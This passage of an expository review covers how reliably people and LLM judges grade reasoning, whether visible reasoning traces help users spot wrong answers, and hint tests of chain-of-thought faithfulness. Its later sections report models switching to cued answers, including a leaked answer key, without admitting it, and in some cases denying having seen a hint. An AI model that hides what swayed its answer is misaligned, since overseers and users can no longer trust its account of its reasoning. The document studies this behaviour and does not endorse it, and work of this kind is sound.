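which gives p of about 5%. The assumption of independence matters here. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions could not have prevented that. If some errors are so subtle that both judges tend to miss them, the judges will agree on a wrong verdict, and the true error rate will be higher than 5%. Double grading can reveal careless mistakes, but two graders with the same blind spot will look perfectly consistent.

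Mathematics competitions usually award points instead of a pass or fail. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs by three models and had five experts score them from 0 to 7, with a separate marking scheme for each problem. For a problem about the roots of a polynomial, the scheme awards one point for reducing it to a simpler case and two points for each of three further stages. A proof that stops after the first of those three stages can earn at most three points, and a proof with a small gap loses one point. The experts treated the schemes as a guide so that they could give credit for valid proofs that took a different approach.

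Forty-one percent of the proofs were scored by more than one expert, and 87.5% of these scores were within a point of each other. The experts then settled their differences by discussion. A language model had drafted the grading schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable, so the others may have caused some of the disagreement.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, report similar figures for two experts who graded 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 United States olympiad. The experts gave identical scores to 58% of the solutions and scores within one point of each other to 85%. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance and gives larger disagreements more weight.

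The 58% rate of identical scores isn't directly comparable to the 90.4% agreement in the Open Proof Corpus, because the experts here chose from eight possible scores instead of two verdicts. Many of their disagreements are about how many points to deduct for an error. None of these studies had the same experts grade with and without a marking scheme, so they can't show how much a scheme improves human agreement. Its most obvious benefit is that two graders who disagree can find the point in dispute.

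### Language models as graders

Because expert time is expensive, researchers increasingly use LLM judges, language models that grade other models' output. A judge can accept an invalid solution or reject a valid one. ProcessBench accounts for both mistakes in a single score, F1 = 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge finds the first error and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts. A judge that accepts every solution has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0. A judge with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 has an F1 of 0.72.

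Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that the available process reward models, which score individual steps, generally did worse on difficult problems than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. These reward models also did worse than one the researchers trained on human judgments of steps. One of the weaker models was trained on estimates of how likely each step was to lead to the right answer, and such estimates can favour false steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports similar results for more recent methods. A reward model trained on automatically produced labels had a very low F1 score on ProcessBench, and the best one in the comparison was trained on many additional step annotations.

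The best LLM judges have agreed with human graders on whether a whole proof is correct about as often as human graders agree with each other. Dekoninck and colleagues tested LLM judges on 292 proofs and found that GPT-5's verdict matched the human one 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. Two human judges agreed 90.4% of the time, though on a different sample. But only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1 scored lower, at 61.4%. A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, by objecting to a sound step in a proof that fails somewhere else.

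Three of the four models that both wrote and graded proofs were least accurate when grading their own. For example, o3's accuracy was 76.9% on its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% on the other models' proofs. Users who want a model's reasoning double-checked may therefore do better to ask a different model.

Scoring proofs from 0 to 7 is harder, and the result depends heavily on what the judge receives. Ma and colleagues had several models grade the same proofs, either with only general instructions or with a reference solution and the marking scheme as well.

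| LLM judge | Within one point of the experts, without scheme and solution | With both | Average excess in points, without | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5% | 76.5% | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 73.2% | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 62.7% | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 66.4% | +2.58 | +0.73 |

Without the extra material, all four were too generous, especially towards bad proofs. On proofs that the experts had scored between 0 and 2, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many. Most of the improvement from the extra material came from the marking scheme. Some of that improvement may have occurred only because the judge and the experts were using the same scheme, since o3's scores moved away from the experts' when Ma and colleagues replaced it with another.

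The researchers also read a sample of the proofs that their best automated judge had graded wrongly. It tended to reward a proof that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated machinery, even if the central claim was false. Sometimes it treated a fatal logical error as a small gap in justification. It could also be too harsh, for instance by penalizing an early slip in an otherwise correct proof.

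Ospanov and colleagues set a harder test by planting errors in official solutions, each chosen to lose specific points under the marking scheme. None of the 14 models they report on reached a kappa of 0.70, even with the scheme and the reference solution, and the highest kappa without them was 0.53. Of four recent models compared using the scheme and a standard prompt, three gave scores that were on average 1.4 to 2.2 points too high. The test uses only six problems, so the figures may not hold for other problems.

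Two differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap between this result and the near-human accuracy in the Open Proof Corpus. First, scoring a proof out of seven requires more than judging whether it is correct. Second, a proof that consists mostly of an official solution reads well throughout, so a judge that responds to competent-looking text has little reason to mark it down.

Repeated grading can reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews each solution eight times, and the solution is rejected if any review reports an error. Suppose each review wrongly objects to a valid proof 5% of the time. If the reviews were independent, a valid proof would pass all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about a third of valid proofs would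 be rejected. An invalid proof that each review misses half the time would pass only 0.4% of the time. In practice, eight reviews by one model are unlikely to be independent, and an error the model doesn't recognise may get through every time.

Only a comparison with human verdicts can show how often each mistake happens. Fang and colleagues describe a design for one in which qualified mathematicians grade 600 responses without knowing which model wrote them or how the automatic reviews turned out. The sample includes many responses to which exactly one of the eight reviews objected, because a single false alarm decides the outcome for those responses. A second mathematician independently grades 180 of the 600.

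### Everyday procedures

Agreement is much lower when there is no proof to check. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) studied step-by-step instructions for practical goals, such as cooking a dish or completing a legal transaction. These are instructions for a person, not chains of thought, but readers similarly have to decide whether a sequence of steps leads to the stated goal.

The researchers asked whether a procedure contained a critical failure, meaning a fault serious enough to prevent success or make the instructions unusable. One model explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days co-owners have to make an offer. The five steps are orderly and mention the right documents, so a reader who doesn't know about the waiting period would see nothing wrong. The annotators could compare the steps with a reference procedure from the web.

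In early trials, many annotators either marked every difference from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the text was coherent. Agreement was only 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chang and colleagues then improved the training material and used a test to select three annotators, who labelled 200 procedures. These annotators' agreement was 0.593 on whether a procedure contained a critical failure and 0.307 on where the first one occurred.

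The annotators were crowd workers, and the procedures required no specialist knowledge. Experts might have agreed more often, so the comparison with mathematics doesn't isolate the effect of the subject. Still, some of the disagreement must come from the task. A recipe that leaves out the cooking time is unusable for a beginner but adequate for a good cook, and even an expert annotator wouldn't know which reader the recipe is for.

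LLM judges matched the majority of the three annotators in 76.5% to 83.0% of cases. GPT-5, the most accurate, accepted 16.3% of the procedures that the annotators considered faulty and rejected 17.6% of those they considered sound. Individual annotators agreed with the other two 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, so GPT-5 agreed with the annotators only slightly less often than they agreed with one another. But the annotators disagreed often enough that matching their majority is weaker evidence of being right than it would be for a proof.

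Expert reading can therefore justify a firm verdict on whether a competition proof is valid, if the expert has a reference solution and a second grader checks the proof independently. That verdict is more reliable than a grader's judgment of where the first error occurs or how many points the proof deserves. In practical advice, a reader can reliably point out a contradiction or a missing legal requirement, but judging whether every step is valid partly means judging what the user already knows. The evidence from competition problems doesn't extend to research mathematics, where there may be no reference solution, or to legal and medical reasoning, where experts may dispute the premises as well as the steps.

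## Whether seeing the reasoning helps users catch wrong answers

Most users don't have the reference solution that would let a mathematician check a chain of thought line by line, and many ask a model because they can't solve the problem themselves. The displayed reasoning may be all they have to help them decide whether to accept the answer. Seeing the reasoning can make users accept more answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so an experiment has to measure both effects.

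### An experiment with five displays

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, set out to study people who could follow a scientific explanation but not check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers expected the study to take about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes per problem.

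They randomly assigned 25 participants to each of five displays:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which another model wrote in under 250 words
- the answer with a post-hoc explanation of why it was correct, from a model that had seen only the question and the answer
- the answer with arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards

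One problem is to evaluate an integral. In the trace, R1 states a rule about symmetric functions, writes "But wait", derives the rule again and then integrates. Near the end it adds "But we must be cautious" and confirms that the rule applies. R1's answer is correct, so the argument against it lists mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one part of the calculation, rather than any that R1 made.

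| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

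The share of right answers accepted is also called recall. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and accuracy is the share of all judgments that were correct. The paper's tables differ by about a percentage point. For example, accuracy with the answer alone is 53.8% in one and 53.1% in another. The figures above are the ones that match the paper's response counts.

Participants who saw only the answer did little better than chance at judging whether it was right. Palod and colleagues conclude in the abstract that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this conclusion about traces. Participants who saw a trace accepted more right answers than those who saw the answer alone, but accepted wrong answers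 at practically the same rate, 54.0% against 54.2%. They were also as accurate as participants who saw the arguments for and against.

False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, contrary to the stronger claim in the introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, because participants who saw that explanation accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

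### Uncertainty in the results

Each display received only about 200 judgments, from about 25 people. Palod and colleagues tested the differences with a statistical model that allows for variation between participants and between problems, but they compared every other display only with the one showing arguments for and against. They did not test the trace against the answer alone, the comparison that matters most for a user deciding whether to open the "thinking" panel.

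By a rough calculation from the published counts, accuracy was 7 points higher with the trace than with the answer alone, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +17 points. The interval for the change in wrong answers accepted is about −14 to +14 points. The data are therefore compatible with the trace helping considerably, but also with it making people accept noticeably more wrong answers. Both intervals should be wider, because they treat all judgments as independent even though each participant made eight and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

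Two of the 12 tests of participants' judgments were significant at the 5% level. In one, accuracy was lower with the answer alone than with the arguments for and against (p = 0.032). But in the paper's simpler comparison of the same two groups, the interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points, which includes zero. In the other significant test, participants accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the arguments for and against (p = 0.017). If the displays made no difference, 12 tests would produce about 0.6 significant results on average.

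Participants also said before each answer whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 63.6% with a trace. Those who said they could not solve the problem did better with a trace, judging correctly 58.9% of the time compared with 46.7% without one. These subgroups are small, especially the first, so the pattern may be chance. If it is real, a plausible explanation is that traces distract people who can already judge the answer and help people who can't.

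Earlier experiments also suggest caution about explanations in general. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and others found in 2025 that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The participants, who were answering general-knowledge questions, relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or contained inconsistencies, which suggests that people do use visible contradictions to judge answers.

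### What "it looks right" is worth as evidence

Suppose a user reads a trace and decides that the answer is right. The strength of that verdict as evidence depends on how often such a reader accepts right answers compared with wrong ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this in a single number. For participants who saw a trace, it is

0.75 / 0.54 ≈ 1.39

A ratio of 1 would mean that the reader's acceptance carried no information. To find out what 1.39 is worth, take a model that is right 90% of the time on problems of this kind, so the odds that a given answer is right are 9 to 1 before anyone reads the trace. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio:

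9 × 1.39 ≈ 12.5

Odds of 12.5 to 1 equal a probability of 12.5/13.5, or about 92.6%, so the reader's approval has raised the probability by less than three points. The same calculation for the other displays gives results from 90.9% for the answer alone to 92.9% for the arguments for and against. Given the sampling error in the two acceptance rates, the likelihood ratio for the trace could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.7, which would put the final probability between 91% and 94%.

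A reader's rejection is also weak evidence. Participants who saw a trace rejected 25% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, an answer they reject still has an 83% chance of being right. A reader who followed their own verdict would be correct only about 72% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepted every answer, because they would reject a quarter of the right answers to catch under half of the few wrong ones. A rejected answer is more likely wrong than right only if the model is right less than about 65% of the time.

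The acceptance rates from the experiment would probably change with a better model, although the calculation assumes they would stay the same. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people who expect a model to be right will tend to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to see. The calculation further assumes that the reader's verdict is the only new evidence and that the reader is like the average participant, who could not check the answer. An expert's verdict can be much stronger evidence. If a judge errs 5% of the time in each direction, roughly the estimate for the former olympiad contestants who graded proofs, the judge's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 19 and would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 90% to 99.4%.

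The false trust rate depends on the model's accuracy in the same way. It was 41.9% for traces in an experiment where half the answers were wrong. It would be about 7% with the same acceptance rates and a model that is right 90% of the time. False trust rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the model was wrong equally often in both.

### When readers find a trace helpful

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The trace is the only one of the four that R1 generated while working out its answer. Participants most often found the one-sided explanations helpful, even though a different model wrote them without access to R1's reasoning.

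The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts for traces.

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 1.05 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 2.3 |

When participants found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, whether or not it was right. They were much more discriminating when they did not find it helpful. One possible reason is that a clear, familiar-sounding trace makes readers feel they have followed an argument, so they stop looking for problems.

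Participants gave their verdict before saying whether the trace helped, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its answer. The counts are also small, but they are still a reason not to treat "I could follow its reasoning" as support for the answer, at least for readers who couldn't have solved the problem.

### Errors that readers notice

In the experiment with exam problems, participants judged only the answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people about the reasoning itself. They took 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description, and had a language model write a sound chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of these chains as they were and inserted a single error into the others:

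- an omission, which removed a necessary premise or step
- a contradiction, such as a step that negated an earlier one
- a hallucination, meaning a made-up detail that was in neither the picture nor the description

The researchers also varied the final verdict, which matched the source dataset's label in half the cases and contradicted it in the other half. Each of 800 online workers saw one case and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

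| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most readers noticed contradictions and made-up details. Fewer than four in ten reported a problem when a step was missing, and since 15.5% reported one in sound reasoning, some of those reports were probably luck. A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to know what should be there. Park and colleagues concede that readers may also have considered a missing premise too obvious to state, as people normally do with one another's arguments.

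The question prompted participants to consider whether there was an error. Someone reading a trace in ordinary use has no such reminder and may well notice fewer errors.

Readers who missed an error had an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who reported the error averaged 1.99. In 27.5% of cases with an omission, the reader both missed it and rated their agreement or trust at least 5. For contradictions and hallucinations, the figure was about half that.

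Park and colleagues gave the same task to six vision-language models, which accept both images and text. These models also had the most trouble with omissions, finding 30% to 68% of them compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Omission detection was 31% with a general question about errors and 90% with a prompt that asked specifically about missing steps, but the second prompt also raised false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50%. Nobody has yet tried the equivalent instruction on the human readers, so we don't know whether it would help them find omissions more than it would make them suspicious of sound reasoning.

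### Agreement with the conclusion

In Park and colleagues' study, users' trust was closely related to their agreement about the outcome (correlation 0.82), but average trust also fell by a full point on the seven-point scale when the reasoning contained a hallucination. The abstract's claim that users often equate trust with agreement about the outcome, "regardless" of flaws in the reasoning, is therefore too strong.

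The correlation also can't show whether people overlook errors because they agree with the verdict or disagree with the verdict because they have found an error. Comparing responses across the randomly varied verdicts is more informative. The table gives the share of participants who reported an error when the verdict matched the dataset's label and when it didn't.

| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted it |
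|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Participants reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was one that most people would reject, and far more in reasoning where the researchers had inserted none. The gap between contradictory and sound reasoning stayed about the same, at 51 points with an accepted verdict and 55 with a rejected one. So disliking the conclusion made people readier to report an error, whether or not the researchers had inserted one, without making them much better at spotting flawed reasoning.

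That reaction is partly sensible. If the verdict really is wrong, the argument for it must have failed somewhere, even if it contains none of the three inserted errors. Some of the 27% may therefore have found a real weakness that the researchers' definition of sound reasoning didn't cover. Moral labels are also more debatable than answers to exam problems. Even so, someone testing a model who judges the reasoning after seeing an answer they like will report fewer errors in it than they would have otherwise.

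### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also wrote confident versions of each chain, with words such as "definitely" and "obviously", and hedged versions, with words such as "might" and "perhaps". The share of participants who reported an error was 50.4% for the hedged versions, 47.0% for the neutral ones and 40.5% for the confident ones. The difference between confident and neutral was statistically significant. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

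These percentages seem to include the sound chains as well as the flawed ones, because they average about 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning in the study and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as real detections, although Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for omissions. We can safely conclude only that people complain less about reasoning that sounds confident.

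Oddly, trust didn't rise as complaints fell. A tester who asked colleagues only how much they trusted a model, and not about errors, would have missed the effect of tone.

### Reasoning written for the reader

If raw traces are hard to use, developers could ask models to write reasoning that people can check more easily. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a system that does this. The model divides its reasoning into steps, each with a goal, premises and an intermediate result. The interface displays the steps separately, and a user can click on any part to see which earlier parts it depends on. If a step is wrong, the user can comment on it, and the model keeps the earlier steps and writes a new continuation from that point.

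The model solved mathematics problems about as well in this format as with an ordinary chain of thought. Participants in Schröppel's user studies rated the format as significantly more useful and easier to use. Listing the premises might also help readers notice a missing one, which is the kind of error they are worst at catching in ordinary reasoning.

But ratings of usefulness can't establish that people catch more errors. In the exam experiment, participants rated the one-sided explanation the most helpful, yet they accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it. They rated the raw trace the least helpful, although their accuracy with it was among the highest. Palod and colleagues cite related work from their own group in which users also found reasoning traces the least interpretable. A format that is pleasant to read might improve people's judgment or only raise their confidence, and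 finding out which requires a test with known right and wrong answers.

### Watching the model work

A "thinking" panel also shows that the model is working, which may affect people even if they don't read it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments by Buell and Norton from 2011 with simulated travel and dating websites. People who watched a display of the site's search while they waited valued the service more than people who received identical results immediately. Buell and Norton called this the labour illusion. The number of sites actually searched made no difference, so the display itself produced the effect. People tended to value the service less as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds.

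Chen and colleagues also summarise two 2026 studies of chatbots. In a laboratory study by Tan and others, participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of an answer. The 2-second group rated the answers less thoughtful than the other two groups did, and less useful than the 9-second group did. Waiting 20 seconds rather than 9 made no difference to the ratings. Jin and Gong found that people accept responses more readily when the text appears word by word rather than line by line, although the difference was smaller when they needed to understand the content.

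Chen and colleagues tested whether delivery matters outside the laboratory, using data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already received the same question, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer, which saved money, or generate a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored ones typically appeared in full within a third of a second.

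When voters chose between a replayed answer and a new one, the replayed answer won 22% of the time. Differences between the texts can't explain this, because the 265 texts that received votes in both forms won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once.

Visitors could also give reasons for their votes. When the identical text appeared at once, they were 7 percentage points more likely to call it incorrect and 12 points more likely to call it superficial, although how fast a text appears doesn't affect whether it is correct. Visitors choose these optional reasons together with the vote, so some may only have been justifying a preference they already had. Either way, a visitor's objection to the content doesn't prove that the content was what they disliked.

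Many of the repeated questions were short and common, such as the capital of France, and ten of them accounted for 62% of the answers in the draw. But the penalty was at least as large for long answers as for short ones. The data don't show why the penalty occurred. People may give credit for visible effort, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace.

### Waiting longer

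The same study found no sign that a longer wait improves people's opinion of an answer. Slow answers are often long answers to hard questions, so simply comparing waiting times would be misleading. Chen and colleagues therefore used days when a model's provider was overloaded, which slowed its answers for reasons unrelated to the question. They estimate that doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning a vote by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. However, each doubling reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from a base of 23%.

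In Tan's laboratory study, a short delay before the first word made answers seem more thoughtful. The field study measured the time until the whole answer had arrived, usually tens of seconds after the first word. Both findings can be true if a brief pause suggests thought and waiting longer doesn't add to that impression.

For reasoning models, the site displayed the chain of thought in a panel above the answer. Chen and colleagues did not test the site without this panel, so their results concern how text appears on the screen, not the effect of visible reasoning. A panel of fresh text could plausibly work like the search display on the travel site and make the answer seem better founded, but neither this study nor the exam experiment isolates that effect.

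### Length and formatting

Length is a more familiar influence on preference votes. In the compar:IA data, which run to May 2026, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often (equivalent to about 10 points for an answer twice as long), after adjusting for which models wrote the two answers. Unlike the replay result, this figure doesn't come from a random draw. Longer answers may contain more of what the visitor wanted, so some of the preference is probably deserved, but we can't tell from the votes how much is for length alone.

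There is less evidence about formatting. Visitors to compar:IA chose "clear formatting" as a reason for their vote about 7 points less often for replayed answers than for new ones, but the difference could be due to chance. We also can't tell from the reasons people tick how many votes were decided by good formatting. Most of the vibe-testers in the survey valued clarity and structure, so formatting probably has some effect on their verdicts.

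## Influences on the answer that the reasoning leaves out

A reader who ignores tone and length and checks every step still sees only what the model wrote, so the reasoning may look sound even if it leaves out something in the prompt that changed the answer. Researchers find such omissions by changing the prompt and comparing the answers, most often with a hint test, which measures one part of faithfulness.

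### How the hint test works

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the new response only if the answer has moved to the cued option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in that response mentions the cue.

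The result is usually called the faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = responses that moved to the cued option and mention the cue / all responses that moved to the cued option

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 four-option questions. When the cue is added, 240 answers change to the cued option, and the reasoning mentions the cue in 90 of those cases, a rate of 37.5%.

Some of the 240 answers would have moved without the cue, because a model can answer differently on a second attempt. In those cases there was no influence to mention. The researcher can estimate how many there were from the two options that were neither the first answer nor the cued one. Suppose 80 answers moved to these options, or 40 per option. If chance moves answers to every option equally often, about 40 of the 240 moved by chance, and the cue changed the other 200. If all 90 mentions belong to those 200, the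 corrected rate is 90/200, or 45%.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) reports that Anthropic has corrected for chance by assuming that a model is equally likely to guess each option. METR objects that a model may have ruled out one or two options, so its guesses fall on the rest. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without any cue. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a cue to the right answer, all 16 changes would have seemed to be caused by the cue. Chance should matter less when the cue points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, because a second attempt is less likely to land on that option.

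### From solved examples to reasoning models

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). For one cue, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's solved examples so that the right answer always had the same letter, such as B. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models rarely mentioned the pattern and instead wrote reasons for the option they chose.

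The first large result on reasoning models came from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises the findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the answers that a cue had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model use cues more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. One would expect this if training rewards only the final answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also refers to cases in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote that they hadn't seen one.

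### Twelve open-weight models

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. The 498 questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning gave the cue as a reason for the answer.

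| Claim in the cue | Answers that moved to the cued option | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

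The sixth cue, a variation on Turpin's pattern, put the wrong option first in the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young leaves it out of these rates.

The judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in the table. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have about the same number of parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training matters more than size. This is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of training.

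DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue 74.8% of the time in this study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit cues, a possibly updated model and a different standard for what counts as an acknowledgment. For example, Anthropic presented the grader cue as Python code, whereas Young described the grader in plain English. Young's cue about unauthorised access also told the model to use the information, which gave the model an obvious reason to mention it.

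Young did not correct for chance, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The models ran at a setting that reduces random variation between attempts, but any change to a prompt can still shift an answer.

### The trace compared with the final answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, searched the reasoning traces and the final answers separately for words related to the cue. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

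The trace is therefore the better place to look, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The search words include "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which could easily occur in a long trace that never refers to the cue. Many final answers are a single letter, with no room for an acknowledgment. GPT-OSS-120B gave little more than the letter in nearly all its grader-cue cases. This study also counted every response that gave the cued answer, even if the model had already chosen that answer without the cue.

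Young's individual examples show more clearly what a user can miss. In its trace for an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reached A as the correct answer, then cited the answer key, which listed C, and switched to C. The user would see only "C". DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about diabetes and catheters is more misleading. In the trace, the model wrote that high blood sugar encourages bacterial growth, which supports option B. Its visible answer gave the cued option, D, and explained that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. Young found no such explanation in the trace.

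If a product shows only a summary of the trace, the summary might also leave out the mention of a cue, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

### Why the text gives no warning

When a reasoning trace omits a cue that influenced the answer, even the full text shows little sign of that influence. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question. When the prompt also includes a professor's opinion that the answer is B, the model compares the four options, finds a reason to prefer B and answers B, without mentioning the professor. Someone who reads only the second response sees an argument for B, as they would if the argument had determined the answer. They would need to compare the two answers to see evidence of the professor's influence.

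Subject knowledge is of limited help. An expert may well find the false step if B is wrong, but will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and there may be no false step to find if B is right. Length isn't a reliable sign either. The Anthropic study found that traces without an acknowledgment tended to be longer, but Young found no consistent relationship between a model's typical trace length and its faithfulness rate.

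### Cases without a planted cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar problem in ordinary questions. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with ten attempts at each question. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both must get one of them wrong.

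One pair of questions is about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but this time it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 198 times and to the second 126 times. A reader who saw only one response could not know that the model applied a different standard when the places changed order.

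Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These figures can't be compared with the results of hint tests, because they are shares of all pairs, whereas a hint test counts only answers that a cue has changed.

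The lowest rates may come entirely from ambiguous questions rather than unfaithful reasoning. In earlier versions of the study, before the researchers removed more of these questions, the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, far more than the share flagged for the best models.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from a lean towards one answer, because a change in wording might lead the model to recall different facts. In the median model, 52% of flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts without a change of argument, which differences in recall might explain. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean in some models' internal activations before the reasoning began. The next section discusses this kind of evidence.

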